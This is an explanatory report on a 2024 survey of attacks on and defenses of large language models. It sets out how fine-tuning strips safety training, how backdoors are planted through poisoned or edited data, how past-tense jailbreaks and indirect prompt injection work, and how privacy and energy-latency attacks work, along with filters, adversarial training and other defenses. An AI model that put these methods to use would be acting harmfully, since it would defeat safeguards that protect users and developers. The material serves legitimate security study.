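# The 2024 survey of attacks and defenses on large language models by Jing Cui and colleagues

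## What is the survey, and why does it say language models are vulnerable?

*Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* is a survey article on the security of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Jing Cui, Yishi Xu, Zhewei Huang, Shuchang Zhou, Jianbin Jiao and Junge Zhang first posted it as a preprint in September 2024. The group is based mainly at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Academy's Institute of Automation, both in Beijing. Cui and colleagues collect and sort other people's papers and judge where the gaps are, with almost no experiments of their own.

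Cui and colleagues ask where research on attacks and defenses stands and what remains open. They concentrate on work from 2023 onwards and warn readers that they leave out foundations. The survey covers a decade of earlier research on fooling image classifiers in a few sentences, and readers who don't know how developers train a chatbot to refuse requests will have to learn it elsewhere.

### Versions

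The text changed enough between versions that it matters which one a reader uses. Version 2, also from September 2024, has three research questions and a separate section on "post-safety alignment", the authors' term for repairs made after ordinary safety training. Version 3, from December 2024, has only two research questions, groups the defenses differently, and covers fine-tuning in much more depth. It also adds a table of attacks and passages on attacks headed "Limitation and Future Work". In this report, "the survey" without a version number means version 3.

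The journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* has since published a rewritten text, *Recent advances in attack and defense approaches of large language models* by Cui, Xu and colleagues (2027), in a volume dated a year ahead. Zekeng Zeng replaces Shuchang Zhou in the author list. The abstract and the 184 references are public, but the article itself requires a login, so readers without one can compare only those parts with the preprint. The references now include work on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and on steering, which changes a model's behavior by altering its internal activations while it runs. In the new abstract, Cui and colleagues describe a survey that starts from model behavior and looks for its "internal representational roots". They have dropped the preprint's promise to propose future directions.

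### The basic concepts, on one example

A public library's chatbot, for example, starts as a pre-trained model, a network that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Alignment training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, such as requests to reveal what another member has borrowed. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), library staff write sample questions with good answers, including polite refusals to questions about other people's loans, and train the model on these. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same question, such as one that lists a neighbor's books and one that declines, and the model is trained towards the answers they prefer. In one RLHF method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a separate reward model learns to predict these preferences, and the chatbot is then trained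 to get a high score from it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot on the pairs of answers without a reward model. Cui and colleagues class DPO as RLHF too.

If someone wants a chatbot to disclose a neighbor's reading list, an input or generation setting that gets it to do so is a jailbreak. In a prompt injection, the chatbot follows an instruction contained in text it was asked to process. For example, a member asks for a summary of a book review, and the chatbot obeys a line in the review that is addressed to it. Data poisoning means corrupting the training data to change how the model later behaves. It can leave a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

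A threat model describes what an attacker wants and what they can see and change. White-box access covers the model's weights and internals, while black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and an adaptive attack is one designed against the particular defense under test. In the survey's own terms, exogenous defenses work around the model, like a filter that checks the library chatbot's answers before a member sees them, while endogenous defenses change the model itself. Either kind can cause over-refusal, also called over-safety or over-defensiveness in the survey, in which a model refuses harmless requests. For example, the chatbot might not say which novels are popular this month because the question mentions borrowing.

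### Six vulnerabilities

Cui's team names six reasons why models remain vulnerable to attack: overfitting, the loss of safety through fine-tuning and quantization, weaknesses of RLHF, the gap between capability and alignment, conflicting objectives, and third-party components. These overlap a good deal, and most arise because alignment training is a small, late adjustment to a network that has already learned nearly everything it can do.

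A model overfits when it stores its training examples instead of the pattern behind them. Large networks have enough adjustable parameters to fit almost any data, even examples with random labels. One result is that models can leak their training data. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could extract passages that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had memorized from its training text. In version 2 of the survey, Cui's team notes that overfitting can also weaken defenses, since a model trained on sample attacks may memorize them and remain vulnerable to slightly different ones. The evidence for memorization is strong, but overfitting is a rather loose explanation of jailbreaks because it does not predict which new inputs will work.

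**Fine-tuning and quantization.** Companies often adapt a finished model to their own task by training it further. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how this affects a model's refusals of harmful requests. They used Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which outsiders could fine-tune only by uploading data to OpenAI. To measure harm, they wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories based on Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and human raters checked the grading.

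There were three kinds of training data. The first was a set of 10 to 100 openly harmful examples. After training on these, both models lost most of their safety training and complied with harmful instructions unlike any in the data. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples were enough and cost under $0.20. The second was a set of ten examples that trained the model to put obedience first. It had much the same effect, but none of the examples were toxic, so a filter for harmful content would have caught little. The third was ordinary public instruction-following collections, such as Alpaca and Dolly, which people use to make models more helpful. These also weakened safety, but less.

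The training objective helps explain this result. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the target answers given the prompts, and no term in the formula rewards the model for keeping its old refusals. Qi and colleagues suggest that harmless data may do damage because the model forgets its earlier training or because being helpful is in tension with being harmless, but they do not settle which explanation is right.

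The models in this experiment are now outdated, but the finding has held up. Other groups removed GPT-4's safety training by fine-tuning later in 2023, and by 2025 there were fine-tuning attacks on DeepSeek's reasoning models. In 2024, Qi and a partly different team proposed a mechanism in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens (word pieces) of an answer, so a small change at the start can undo it. However, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that the loss of safety depends heavily on the prompt template, the fixed text placed around the user's message, during training and use. The size of the effect in benign cases therefore depends partly on how the customer does the fine-tuning.

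Quantization stores weights at lower precision to save memory, which slightly changes every weight after safety training is over. The case that this makes models less safe is weaker. Peng and colleagues (2024), cited in version 3, found that aligned models have a "safety basin", a range within which small random changes to the weights leave safety intact. This suggests that ordinary rounding is often harmless, though another cited study reported more successful jailbreaks after quantization. Deliberate attacks are a clearer danger. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), which the journal version cites, Egashira and colleagues built models that behave well at full precision but badly once a user quantizes them.

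In RLHF, human preferences reach the model through data and, in PPO, through a reward model, and problems can arise in both. The reward model only approximates what people want, so a chatbot can learn to score well without behaving well. An attacker can also tamper with the preference data. Version 2 of the survey cites a comparison in which an attacker had to poison at least 4% of the data to compromise PPO-based training, while 0.5% was enough for DPO.

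The survey's other piece of evidence concerns what preference training changes inside a model, even when nobody tampers with it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT2-medium, a small model with 24 layers. Each layer contains a block whose output is a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here x is the model's internal state at that point in the text. Each "key" vector k determines how strongly its paired "value" vector v fires, and v pushes the next word in some direction. To find the value vectors that push towards abuse, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states, using 561,808 online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. The classifier was right 94% of the time. They then picked out the 128 value vectors whose directions were closest to the classifier's. These vectors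 do contribute to the abuse, since subtracting just one of them while the model wrote cut its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts known to provoke abuse.

Next came DPO. The team generated 24,576 pairs of continuations, one toxic and one not, and trained on them until progress stopped, after about 6,000 pairs. The DPO loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\log P-\beta\log N)$$

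where P is the probability of the preferred continuation under the model in training, divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the original, and N is the same ratio for the rejected one. The constant β sets how sharply the loss reacts to the difference. The loss falls as P rises and N drops. Nothing in it requires the model to lose the ability to write the rejected text.

Toxicity fell to 0.208, with little loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text. But Lee and colleagues found that the weights had hardly moved. Every set of parameters kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the same direction. The toxic value vectors were still there, but many tiny shifts across the layers had added up to an offset in the internal state reaching them. That state now tended to miss the regions where the toxic keys respond. The researchers could bring the toxic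 behavior back by reactivating those vectors.

It is unclear how far this result generalizes, because GPT2-medium was never a chat assistant and abusive language is a narrower problem than compliance with harmful requests. In *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues also found that reduced activity in toxic neurons explains only part of the drop in toxicity, with the rest spread over many other neurons. The broader conclusion, that preference training suppresses a behavior without deleting it, has more support. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which the journal version cites, Arditi and colleagues showed that erasing one direction from the internal activations of open chat models largely switches off their refusals. This also helps explain Qi's result with ten examples, because shallow suppression takes little training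 to remove.

**The gap between capability and alignment.** This heading and the next draw on one paper, *Jailbroken* (2023) by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt. Pre-training covers a vast range of languages, formats and encodings, while safety training covers a much smaller set of requests, mostly in plain English. A model can therefore understand and answer a request in a form that its safety training didn't cover. Wei and his co-authors call this mismatched generalization. By their account, a more capable model isn't automatically safer, because each new skill may let it understand another form of request that it hasn't been trained to refuse. They conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and Cui's team repeats the point in its discussion.

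**Conflicting objectives.** Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. For instance, the attacker can add to a harmful request an innocent-looking instruction about the answer's format that the model would violate by refusing. When the goals conflict, the model sometimes complies with the harmful request.

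Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested both ideas on GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They ran about thirty attacks on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, and checked the results on 317 further requests. Attacks that combined the two weaknesses were among the strongest. For each of the 32 requests, at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one on Claude. That success rate is for an attacker who tries every attack and keeps whatever works, so the rate for any single attempt could be much lower.

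Those models have long been superseded, and their scores no longer indicate how a current system would do. The diagnosis has held up better, since researchers later found the same coverage gap with less common languages, with ciphers and, in 2024, with requests put in the past tense. Wolf and colleagues (2023) also gave the diagnosis theoretical support in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proving within a simplified model that if alignment leaves an unwanted behavior any probability, some prompt can bring it out, and longer prompts make it more likely. The proof does not establish how hard such a prompt is to find, which matters most in practice.

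**Third-party components.** A deployed chatbot usually combines a base model that someone else trained, small add-on weight files from a public site, a search tool, and a database of documents. The chatbot's developer has checked few of these parts. Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that text on an outside web page can carry instructions into an application that reads it. In *LoRA-as-an-Attack!* (2024), Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor in an add-on weight file and share the file as a useful extra.

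Retraining the language model would not necessarily fix these vulnerabilities, since the fault may lie in another part of the system. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh give an example in *Plug and Pray* (2023). Many systems that accept pictures use a ready-made image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers that the language model can use. The researchers designed harmful images using only the encoder, which anyone can download, without access to the language model's weights.

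## How does the survey classify attacks?

Cui and colleagues classify attacks mainly by when they happen in a model's life cycle. Attacks on post-training target the stage in which developers fine-tune and align a pre-trained model, and include attacks on supervised fine-tuning and on RLHF. Adversarial attacks, which include jailbreaks and prompt injection, happen once people are using the model. The other two families are defined by the attacker's goal. Privacy attacks try to learn something about people's data, and energy-latency attacks waste computing time. The scheme is fairly useful for organizing attacks, but it mixes two principles, so attacks carried out in the same way can fall into different families. For example, an attacker may carry out either a jailbreak or a privacy attack by typing questions into a finished chatbot.

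The survey's overview table has seven rows. The version below leaves out the columns on defenses and on the attack surface, which is the part of the system that an attack targets. "Integrity" means that the model behaves as its developer intended, and "utility" means that it remains useful.

| Attack | Weakness exploited | Access needed | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| On SFT | Safety lost in fine-tuning and quantization; overfitting | White-box or black-box, with control of fine-tuning data or use of a fine-tuning service | Damage utility or integrity |
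| On RLHF | Weaknesses of RLHF; overfitting | White-box or black-box, with control of preference data or reward-model data | Damage utility or integrity |
| Jailbreaks | Gap between capability and alignment; conflicting objectives | Black-box for prompts, white-box for changes to generation | Damage integrity; leak private data |
| Prompt injection | Over-reliance on prompts; weak parsing of prompts | Black-box, with control of some input | Damage integrity |
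| Inference | Memorization; overfitting | Black-box or white-box, with sight of the outputs | Leak private data |
| Extraction | Memorization; overfitting | Black-box or white-box, with many queries | Leak private data |
| Energy-latency | Inefficient handling of some inputs; no limits on resources | Black-box, with crafted inputs | Damage utility |

The table doesn't quite match the survey's own list of six vulnerabilities. It leaves out third-party components, although prompt injections often arrive through them. It also gives weaknesses for prompt injection and energy-latency attacks that don't correspond to any of the six.

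### Backdoors and poisoned training data

Training a large model from scratch costs too much for most attackers, so Cui's team expects them to concentrate on the later stages. The survey describes three attacks on fine-tuning, each with a different threat model.

In Virtual Prompt Injection, the attacker adds examples to the fine-tuning data so that the trained model answers questions on a chosen subject as if the user had included an extra instruction. The instruction never appears in the user's message, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, tested the attack on Alpaca 7B, a model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In one experiment meant to turn the model's answers about Joe Biden negative, the share of negative answers rose from 0% to 40%.

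The survey reports this rise correctly but says it took poisoning 1% of the data, when it took only 52 examples, or 0.1%. Poisoning ten times as much data, the full 1%, raised the share only slightly further, to 44.5%. Cui's team also considers poisoned data hard to filter out without inspecting each example, but Yan and colleagues found that filtering the data by quality was an effective defense.

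An attacker who has the model's weights needs very little training data. With a method called BadEdit, the attacker writes the backdoor directly into the weights, using techniques that other researchers developed for changing single facts in a model. These techniques rely on the same key-value view of the model that Lee's team used to study toxicity. In BadEdit, the trigger is the key and the attacker's chosen output is the value.

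The survey credits BadEdit to Chen and Shu, but the paper it cites by them is about detecting misinformation written by language models. The method comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2024), whose paper *BadEdit* is missing from the survey's reference list. They needed 15 examples and about two minutes, and the backdoor worked nearly every time. When they instead fine-tuned GPT2-XL on 15 poisoned examples in the ordinary way, the backdoor worked 74% of the time, and the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test fell by about a quarter. Li and colleagues tested BadEdit on fairly narrow tasks, such as classifying texts and checking facts, so their success rate is weak evidence of how easily the method would make a chatbot stop refusing requests.

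An attacker who can only upload data to a company's fine-tuning service can use covert malicious fine-tuning. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of examples that each look innocuous but together teach the model to answer encoded harmful requests with encoded harmful answers. GPT-4 trained on this dataset acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time, and none of the defenses (dataset inspection, safety evaluations, and input and output filters) detected the attack. Qi and colleagues had already shown that training data without toxic content can undo a model's refusals. Halawi's result is more worrying for a company that sells fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model also passes its safety tests.

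Cui and colleagues conclude that all three attacks achieve high success rates with few resources. The attacks clearly need few resources, but the success rates measure different things: how often an answer turns negative, how often a trigger produces a chosen output, and how often a model complies with a harmful request. The survey's remarks on how long attacks last are also hard to reconcile. In discussing limitations, Cui and colleagues write that attacks on post-training tend not to last because users later fine-tune the model on clean data. Yet a few paragraphs earlier they report, correctly, that BadEdit's backdoors survive such fine-tuning.

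**Poisoning preference data.** For RLHF, the survey separates attacks on weaknesses in the algorithms from attacks on the data, including the reward model's training data. It gives the poisoning thresholds mentioned earlier, 4% of the data for PPO and 0.5% for DPO, which also appear in version 3. The survey takes both figures from *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* by Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), who ran only the DPO experiments themselves. The PPO figure comes from an attack by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr (2023), which the survey wrongly describes as an attack on DPO training.

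Pathmanathan and colleagues used 42,537 preference pairs released by Anthropic, so 0.5% is about 212 pairs. In each poisoned pair, they added a trigger to the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. To choose the pairs, they trained a clean model with DPO, ranked all pairs by how strongly that model favored the preferred answer, and poisoned those at the top. When prompts contained the trigger, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the resulting Llama 2 7B model's answers at 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. When the team picked pairs at random, they had to poison 4% of the data to reach about the same score, 3.43.

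When the poisoned pairs were chosen at random, DPO was about as hard to poison as PPO. DPO was more vulnerable only when the attacker could select the pairs, and a comparable selection had not helped against PPO. Selecting them requires white-box access to a cleanly trained model, preferably of the same kind as the target, because the best pairs for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma. Without a trigger, even well-chosen pairs had to make up about 25% of the data, which Pathmanathan and colleagues call impractical. The survey gives the 0.5% figure without mentioning any of these conditions, which makes DPO look more vulnerable than the experiments justify.

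A percentage may also be the wrong measure. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

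The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. Souly's team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked. Experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same result.

Souly and colleagues did not test RLHF, so their work does not directly overturn the 0.5% and 4% thresholds. If the pattern also holds for RLHF, however, the same 212 pairs would be enough in a dataset ten times as large, where they would make up only 0.05% of the data, and developers could not rely on a larger dataset for protection. The main gap in the evidence is that the team did not test whether its backdoors survive realistic safety training. In an experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

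### Jailbreaks

Cui and colleagues announce three categories of jailbreak and then list five:

- Simple input modifications change the wording or form of a request. Examples are translation into a language with little training data, a change of tense, and a long prompt filled with examples of bad behavior.
- Automated optimization uses a search algorithm to find text that works. Some of these texts are universal, meaning that the same one works for many requests and on several models.
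- In LLM-empowered approaches, a second language model writes the attacks and revises them in light of the target's answers.
- Multi-step approaches combine several techniques, for instance to get at private information that the model would not give in reply to a direct question.
- Attacks that do not rely on the prompt interfere with how the model generates text. The attacker may change the settings that control how randomly it picks words, force particular words into the answer, or use smaller models to steer a larger one.

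The boundaries between the survey's categories are loose. Tree of Attacks, which the survey files under automated optimization, also relies on a second language model to write its prompts. The survey's example of a "sophisticated" multi-step attack comes from a paper with "simple adaptive attacks" in its title. For a defender, it is probably more useful to ask what access each attack requires. Anyone with a chat window can rephrase a request, but forcing words into an answer usually requires control over the software that runs the model.

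The change of tense shows how little effort a jailbreak can take. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, one of two benchmarks that the survey recommends. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each request up to 20 times as a question about the past, and the attack counted as successful if at least one of the 20 answers was unsafe. With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88%. It reached 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27% on Llama-3 8B. (The survey elsewhere names GPT-4 among the models that this attack broke, but in the experiments it was only a judge.)

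The 88% depends on both the number of attempts and the judge. A single attempt on GPT-4o succeeded 57% of the time, and the rate after 20 attempts was 65% with Llama-3 70B as the judge. Both rates are far above the 1% for direct requests. Questions about the future worked less well, at 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As one explanation, Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models treat questions about history as more innocent than questions about what someone might do next.

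Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried attack texts that an optimization algorithm had found on another model. According to the Llama-3 judge, these succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% to GPT-4o. This suggests that OpenAI had defended GPT-4o against a known attack but not against the simpler past-tense one. The past-tense attack was also easy to block. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix in which 5% of the examples were refusals of past-tense requests, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but over-refusal on harmless requests about similar topics rose from 3% to 22%. With only 2% refusals in the mix, over-refusal was 6%, and the attack still worked on 24% of requests.

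### Prompt injection

The survey uses a translation request to illustrate prompt injection, in which a model treats data as an instruction. Suppose a library member asks the chatbot to translate the sentence "How do I renew my card?" into Chinese. The sentence is data, so the chatbot should translate it. If it explains how to renew a card instead, it has treated the data as an instruction. This can happen because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them.

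In a direct injection the attacker types the misleading text into the prompt. In an indirect one the attacker puts it in a document, email or web page that the model will later read on someone else's behalf. Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, consider indirect injection especially dangerous in systems that load outside content automatically. Cui and colleagues report that researchers have shifted towards it because many models resist direct attacks. (One of their citations here leads to the wrong paper, since the survey has swapped the labels of two 2024 papers by different authors named Kumar, one about prompt injection and the other about fine-tuning and quantization.)

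The distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking is less settled than the survey implies. Cui and colleagues say that jailbreaks aim to get past safety restrictions, while prompt injections manipulate the input to replace the original instructions. Li and Fung call the two "closely related and often overlapping" and write that jailbreaks often use prompt injection. Yan and colleagues go further and give jailbreaking as an example of direct prompt injection.

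The survey defines jailbreaks by their goal and injections by their mechanism, and recognizing this resolves much of the disagreement. An attack can be both, or either one alone. A harmful question in the past tense is a jailbreak without injection, because the user asks for exactly what they want and no data is involved. A hidden line in a book review that makes the library chatbot recommend a particular shop is an injection, but it need not break any safety rule. If the hidden line makes the chatbot reveal another member's loans, the attack is both. The survey's translation example is also both, because the sentence to be translated is a harmful question that the model should refuse to answer.

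The distinction matters in practice because the user is the attacker in a typical jailbreak but usually a victim in an indirect injection. A developer can respond to jailbreaks by training the model to refuse, but refusing a victim's reasonable request would not help them.

### Privacy attacks

Cui and colleagues divide privacy attacks into inference, where the attacker works out a fact about someone's data, and extraction, where the attacker gets the model to reproduce its training text. The main kind of inference attack is membership inference, where the attacker tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if the model was trained on the records of one clinic.

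Most such attacks use the model's loss, a number that is lower the more predictable the model finds a text. Models tend to have a lower loss on texts they have trained on, but they also have a low loss on anything short and commonplace. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, correct for this by comparing each text with close variants, or neighbors, in which another model has replaced a word. The attacker concludes that a text x was in the training data if

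$$L(x)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\tilde{x}_i)<\gamma$$

where L is the loss, the x̃ᵢ are the n neighbors and γ is a threshold that the attacker sets.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An attacker wants to know whether a library trained its chatbot on the complaint "The heating in the reading room failed again on Tuesday." The model's loss on this sentence is 2.1. Three variants, with "broke" for "failed", "study" for "reading" and "Thursday" for "Tuesday", have losses of 3.0, 2.9 and 3.1, an average of 3.0. The difference is −0.9. If the threshold is −0.5, the attacker concludes that the complaint was in the training data, because that would explain why its loss is so much lower than that of nearly identical sentences. An attacker who looked only at the loss would have picked "Thank you for your help" first, since its loss is 1.2. But its variants average 1.3, and a difference of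 −0.1 does not reach the threshold.

Earlier attacks compared the model's loss with that of a second model trained on similar data, which requires the attacker to know what the training data looked like. The survey claims that the neighborhood attack is more effective than such attacks with perfect knowledge of the training data. Mattern and colleagues claim only that it is competitive with them, and in most of their results it does worse. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on 60,000 news summaries and tested whether attackers could tell these from 60,000 others. With the threshold set so that 1% of the unused texts were wrongly flagged, the neighborhood attack identified 8.29% of the training texts, while the attacker with perfect knowledge identified 18.90%. On Wikipedia text, the figures were 2.32% and 11.70%. On news, the neighborhood attack did better only at the strictest setting,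 with 0.01% false alarms, where it identified 0.29% of the training texts and the attacker with perfect knowledge identified 0.16%.

The attack did better than attackers with imperfect knowledge, who found less than 5% of the news texts at the 1% setting. That comparison is more realistic, and the survey could have used it to make its case. As Cui's team acknowledges, the attack won't work on many commercial services, because it needs the loss and they return only the finished text.

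The survey also covers attribute inference, in which an attacker deduces facts such as a person's age or location. Its main example, by Robin Staab and colleagues (2023), fits the scheme badly because the model is the attacker's tool. The attacker gives a language model a person's online comments and asks it to guess who wrote them. The private facts come from the comments, so securing the model's training data would not prevent the attack.

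Cui and colleagues begin their discussion of extraction with the GPT-2 result described earlier, then add later work on larger models. One newer method exploits models' memorization of special characters together with the surrounding text, and has recovered code, web pages and personal details. Extraction gives an attacker more than membership inference does, because the attacker doesn't need to have the text already.

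### Energy-latency attacks

An energy-latency attack makes a model do more computation than a request needs, usually by prompting a very long answer. The operator pays for the extra computation, and other users may have to wait. A model stops writing when it produces a special end marker, so an attacker can search for small changes to the input that make this marker less likely.

This part of the survey offers little evidence. Cui and colleagues describe a method of this kind for translation systems and a slowdown attack on networks that normally stop computing early on easy inputs, then argue that attackers could adapt such methods to language models. They say that researchers have not yet studied this much in language models. Yet the paper they cite for the translation attack has "efficiency degradation of large language models" in its title.

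Cui and colleagues also report their own observation that LLaMA models tend to start unnecessary calculations when an input contains numbers and the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. This is plausible, but they give no data for it. They don't report which LLaMA models they tried, how many prompts they used, or how much longer the answers became. Without a comparison to the same prompts with the numbers removed, a reader cannot tell whether the numbers caused the extra work or the models simply write more when asked to reason.

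## Which defenses does it review, and how have they held up?

Cui and colleagues sort defenses by where they act. Exogenous defenses are red teaming, content filtering and inference guidance, and endogenous defenses are adversarial training, safety fine-tuning and model merging. The start of the chapter also introduces hybrid defenses, which combine both kinds, but no section covers them. This gap is unfortunate because OpenAI and Anthropic now protect their models with such combinations.

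### Defenses around the model

Red teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. The survey describes four steps: simulate an attack scenario, generate test cases, check whether the model fails, and use the findings to improve it. Perez and colleagues automated the middle two steps in 2022 by having one language model write test questions while a classifier flagged harmful answers. For the library chatbot, the question-writing model might produce thousands of questions that try to extract loan records. Red teaming is an odd fit for the exogenous group because it doesn't make the model safer until someone acts on the findings, often by retraining the model.

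Cui's team objects that red teaming takes money and skilled people, and that nobody has comprehensive statistics on how well it works. The second objection is less true now. The UK AI Security Institute reported dozens of vulnerabilities from its 2025 biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, and 62,000 from a test of AI agents with the security company Gray Swan. But these are counts of problems found, and they don't show how much safer the systems became.

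**Content filtering.** A filter screens what goes into the model or what comes out. The survey separates rule-based filters from learned ones, such as OpenAI's Moderation service. One rule-based filter, by Alon and Kamfonas (2023), uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

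Here n is the number of tokens in the text x, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. If every token has probability 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Attack strings found by an optimization algorithm often look like gibberish, with perplexities in the thousands, so the filter blocks any prompt above a threshold. A past-tense question would pass because it reads like ordinary English.

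SmoothLLM exploits a different weakness of the same attack strings, which tend to stop working when a few characters change. It makes several copies of a prompt and randomly alters characters in each, which usually leaves a harmless question understandable. It then runs the model on all the copies and combines the results.

According to Cui and colleagues, fixed rules become outdated as attackers change their methods, while learned filters need training data that covers the full variety of harmful content. Either kind can block harmless text or miss harmful text. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off by running nine defenses against 20 jailbreaks on 11 models. On the six models available only through an interface, SmoothLLM lowered the average attack success rate from 26.5% to 22.8% and took about 104 seconds per run. A crude output filter with a list of forbidden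 phrases lowered the rate to 2.7%, but it also reduced accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 60.6 percentage points. A perplexity filter had little effect, but it scored the models' answers, so the result isn't a direct test of Alon and Kamfonas's filter for prompts.

**Inference guidance** steers a model while it answers, without retraining it. The simplest method is the self-reminder of Xie and colleagues (2023), which wraps the user's message in an instruction to respond responsibly. Safety-aware decoding, by Xu and colleagues (2024), raises the probability that the next token belongs to a refusal and lowers the probability of tokens the attacker wants. Suppose that after a jailbreak the library chatbot would begin its answer with "Sure" with probability 0.6 and "Sorry" with probability 0.3. The method might change these to 0.2 and 0.7. Changing the opening matters because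 the rest of the answer tends to follow from it.

According to the survey, the main drawback is that models guided this way often give overly cautious and less informative answers. Some methods also slow the model down, and attackers keep finding new ways around them.

### Defenses that change the model

Adversarial training trains a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to handle them. The survey gives the standard formula:

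$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The model f has parameters θ. An input x and its correct output y come from the data distribution 𝒟, and 𝔼 is the average over that distribution. The attacker adds a perturbation δ from a permitted set 𝒮, so the model's output becomes f_θ(x+δ). The loss ℒ measures how far this output is from y. The inner maximum is the largest loss that a permitted perturbation can cause on each example. The outer minimum is the smallest average of these losses that any choice of θ can achieve, and training seeks the parameters that achieve it.

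Take a single request for a neighbor's reading list, which the library chatbot should refuse, and let 𝒮 contain three options: leave the request unchanged, misspell it, or put it in the past tense. The losses for two candidate models, with invented numbers, are:

| Model | Unchanged | Misspelled | Past tense | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

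A developer who looked at the average would choose A. Adversarial training chooses B, because an attacker will use whichever form works best, and B's worst loss is 0.7 against A's 1.2. (In practice, training adjusts one model step by step instead of choosing between two finished ones.)

The example also shows two of the limits that Cui and colleagues name. First, B does worse on the unchanged request, which is the familiar trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance. Second, choosing B guarantees nothing about forms outside 𝒮, such as the same request in cipher. For images, 𝒮 can be all changes too small to see, but nobody can list all the ways to reword a sentence. A third limit is overfitting to the training attacks, as described earlier.

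Latent adversarial training, by Casper and colleagues (2024), is meant to remove the need to list attacks in advance. It perturbs the model's hidden activations instead of its input text, in the hope that one perturbation can represent many prompts no one has thought of, including ones that trigger a backdoor.

**Safety fine-tuning.** Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and one remedy is to mix some safety examples into the fine-tuning data. Bianchi and colleagues (2023) found that a small number of these examples helps considerably without making the model less useful. But Cui's team also cites work by Huang and colleagues (2024) in which such defenses failed when the learning rate was high or training ran for many rounds, settings that a malicious customer may be able to choose.

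"Shallow alignment" refers to the finding by Qi's team that safety training mostly affects the opening tokens of an answer. The model learns little about what to do once it has started to comply. Qi's team proposed two remedies. One adds training examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, so that the model learns to recover. The other limits how far later fine-tuning can change the probabilities of the opening tokens.

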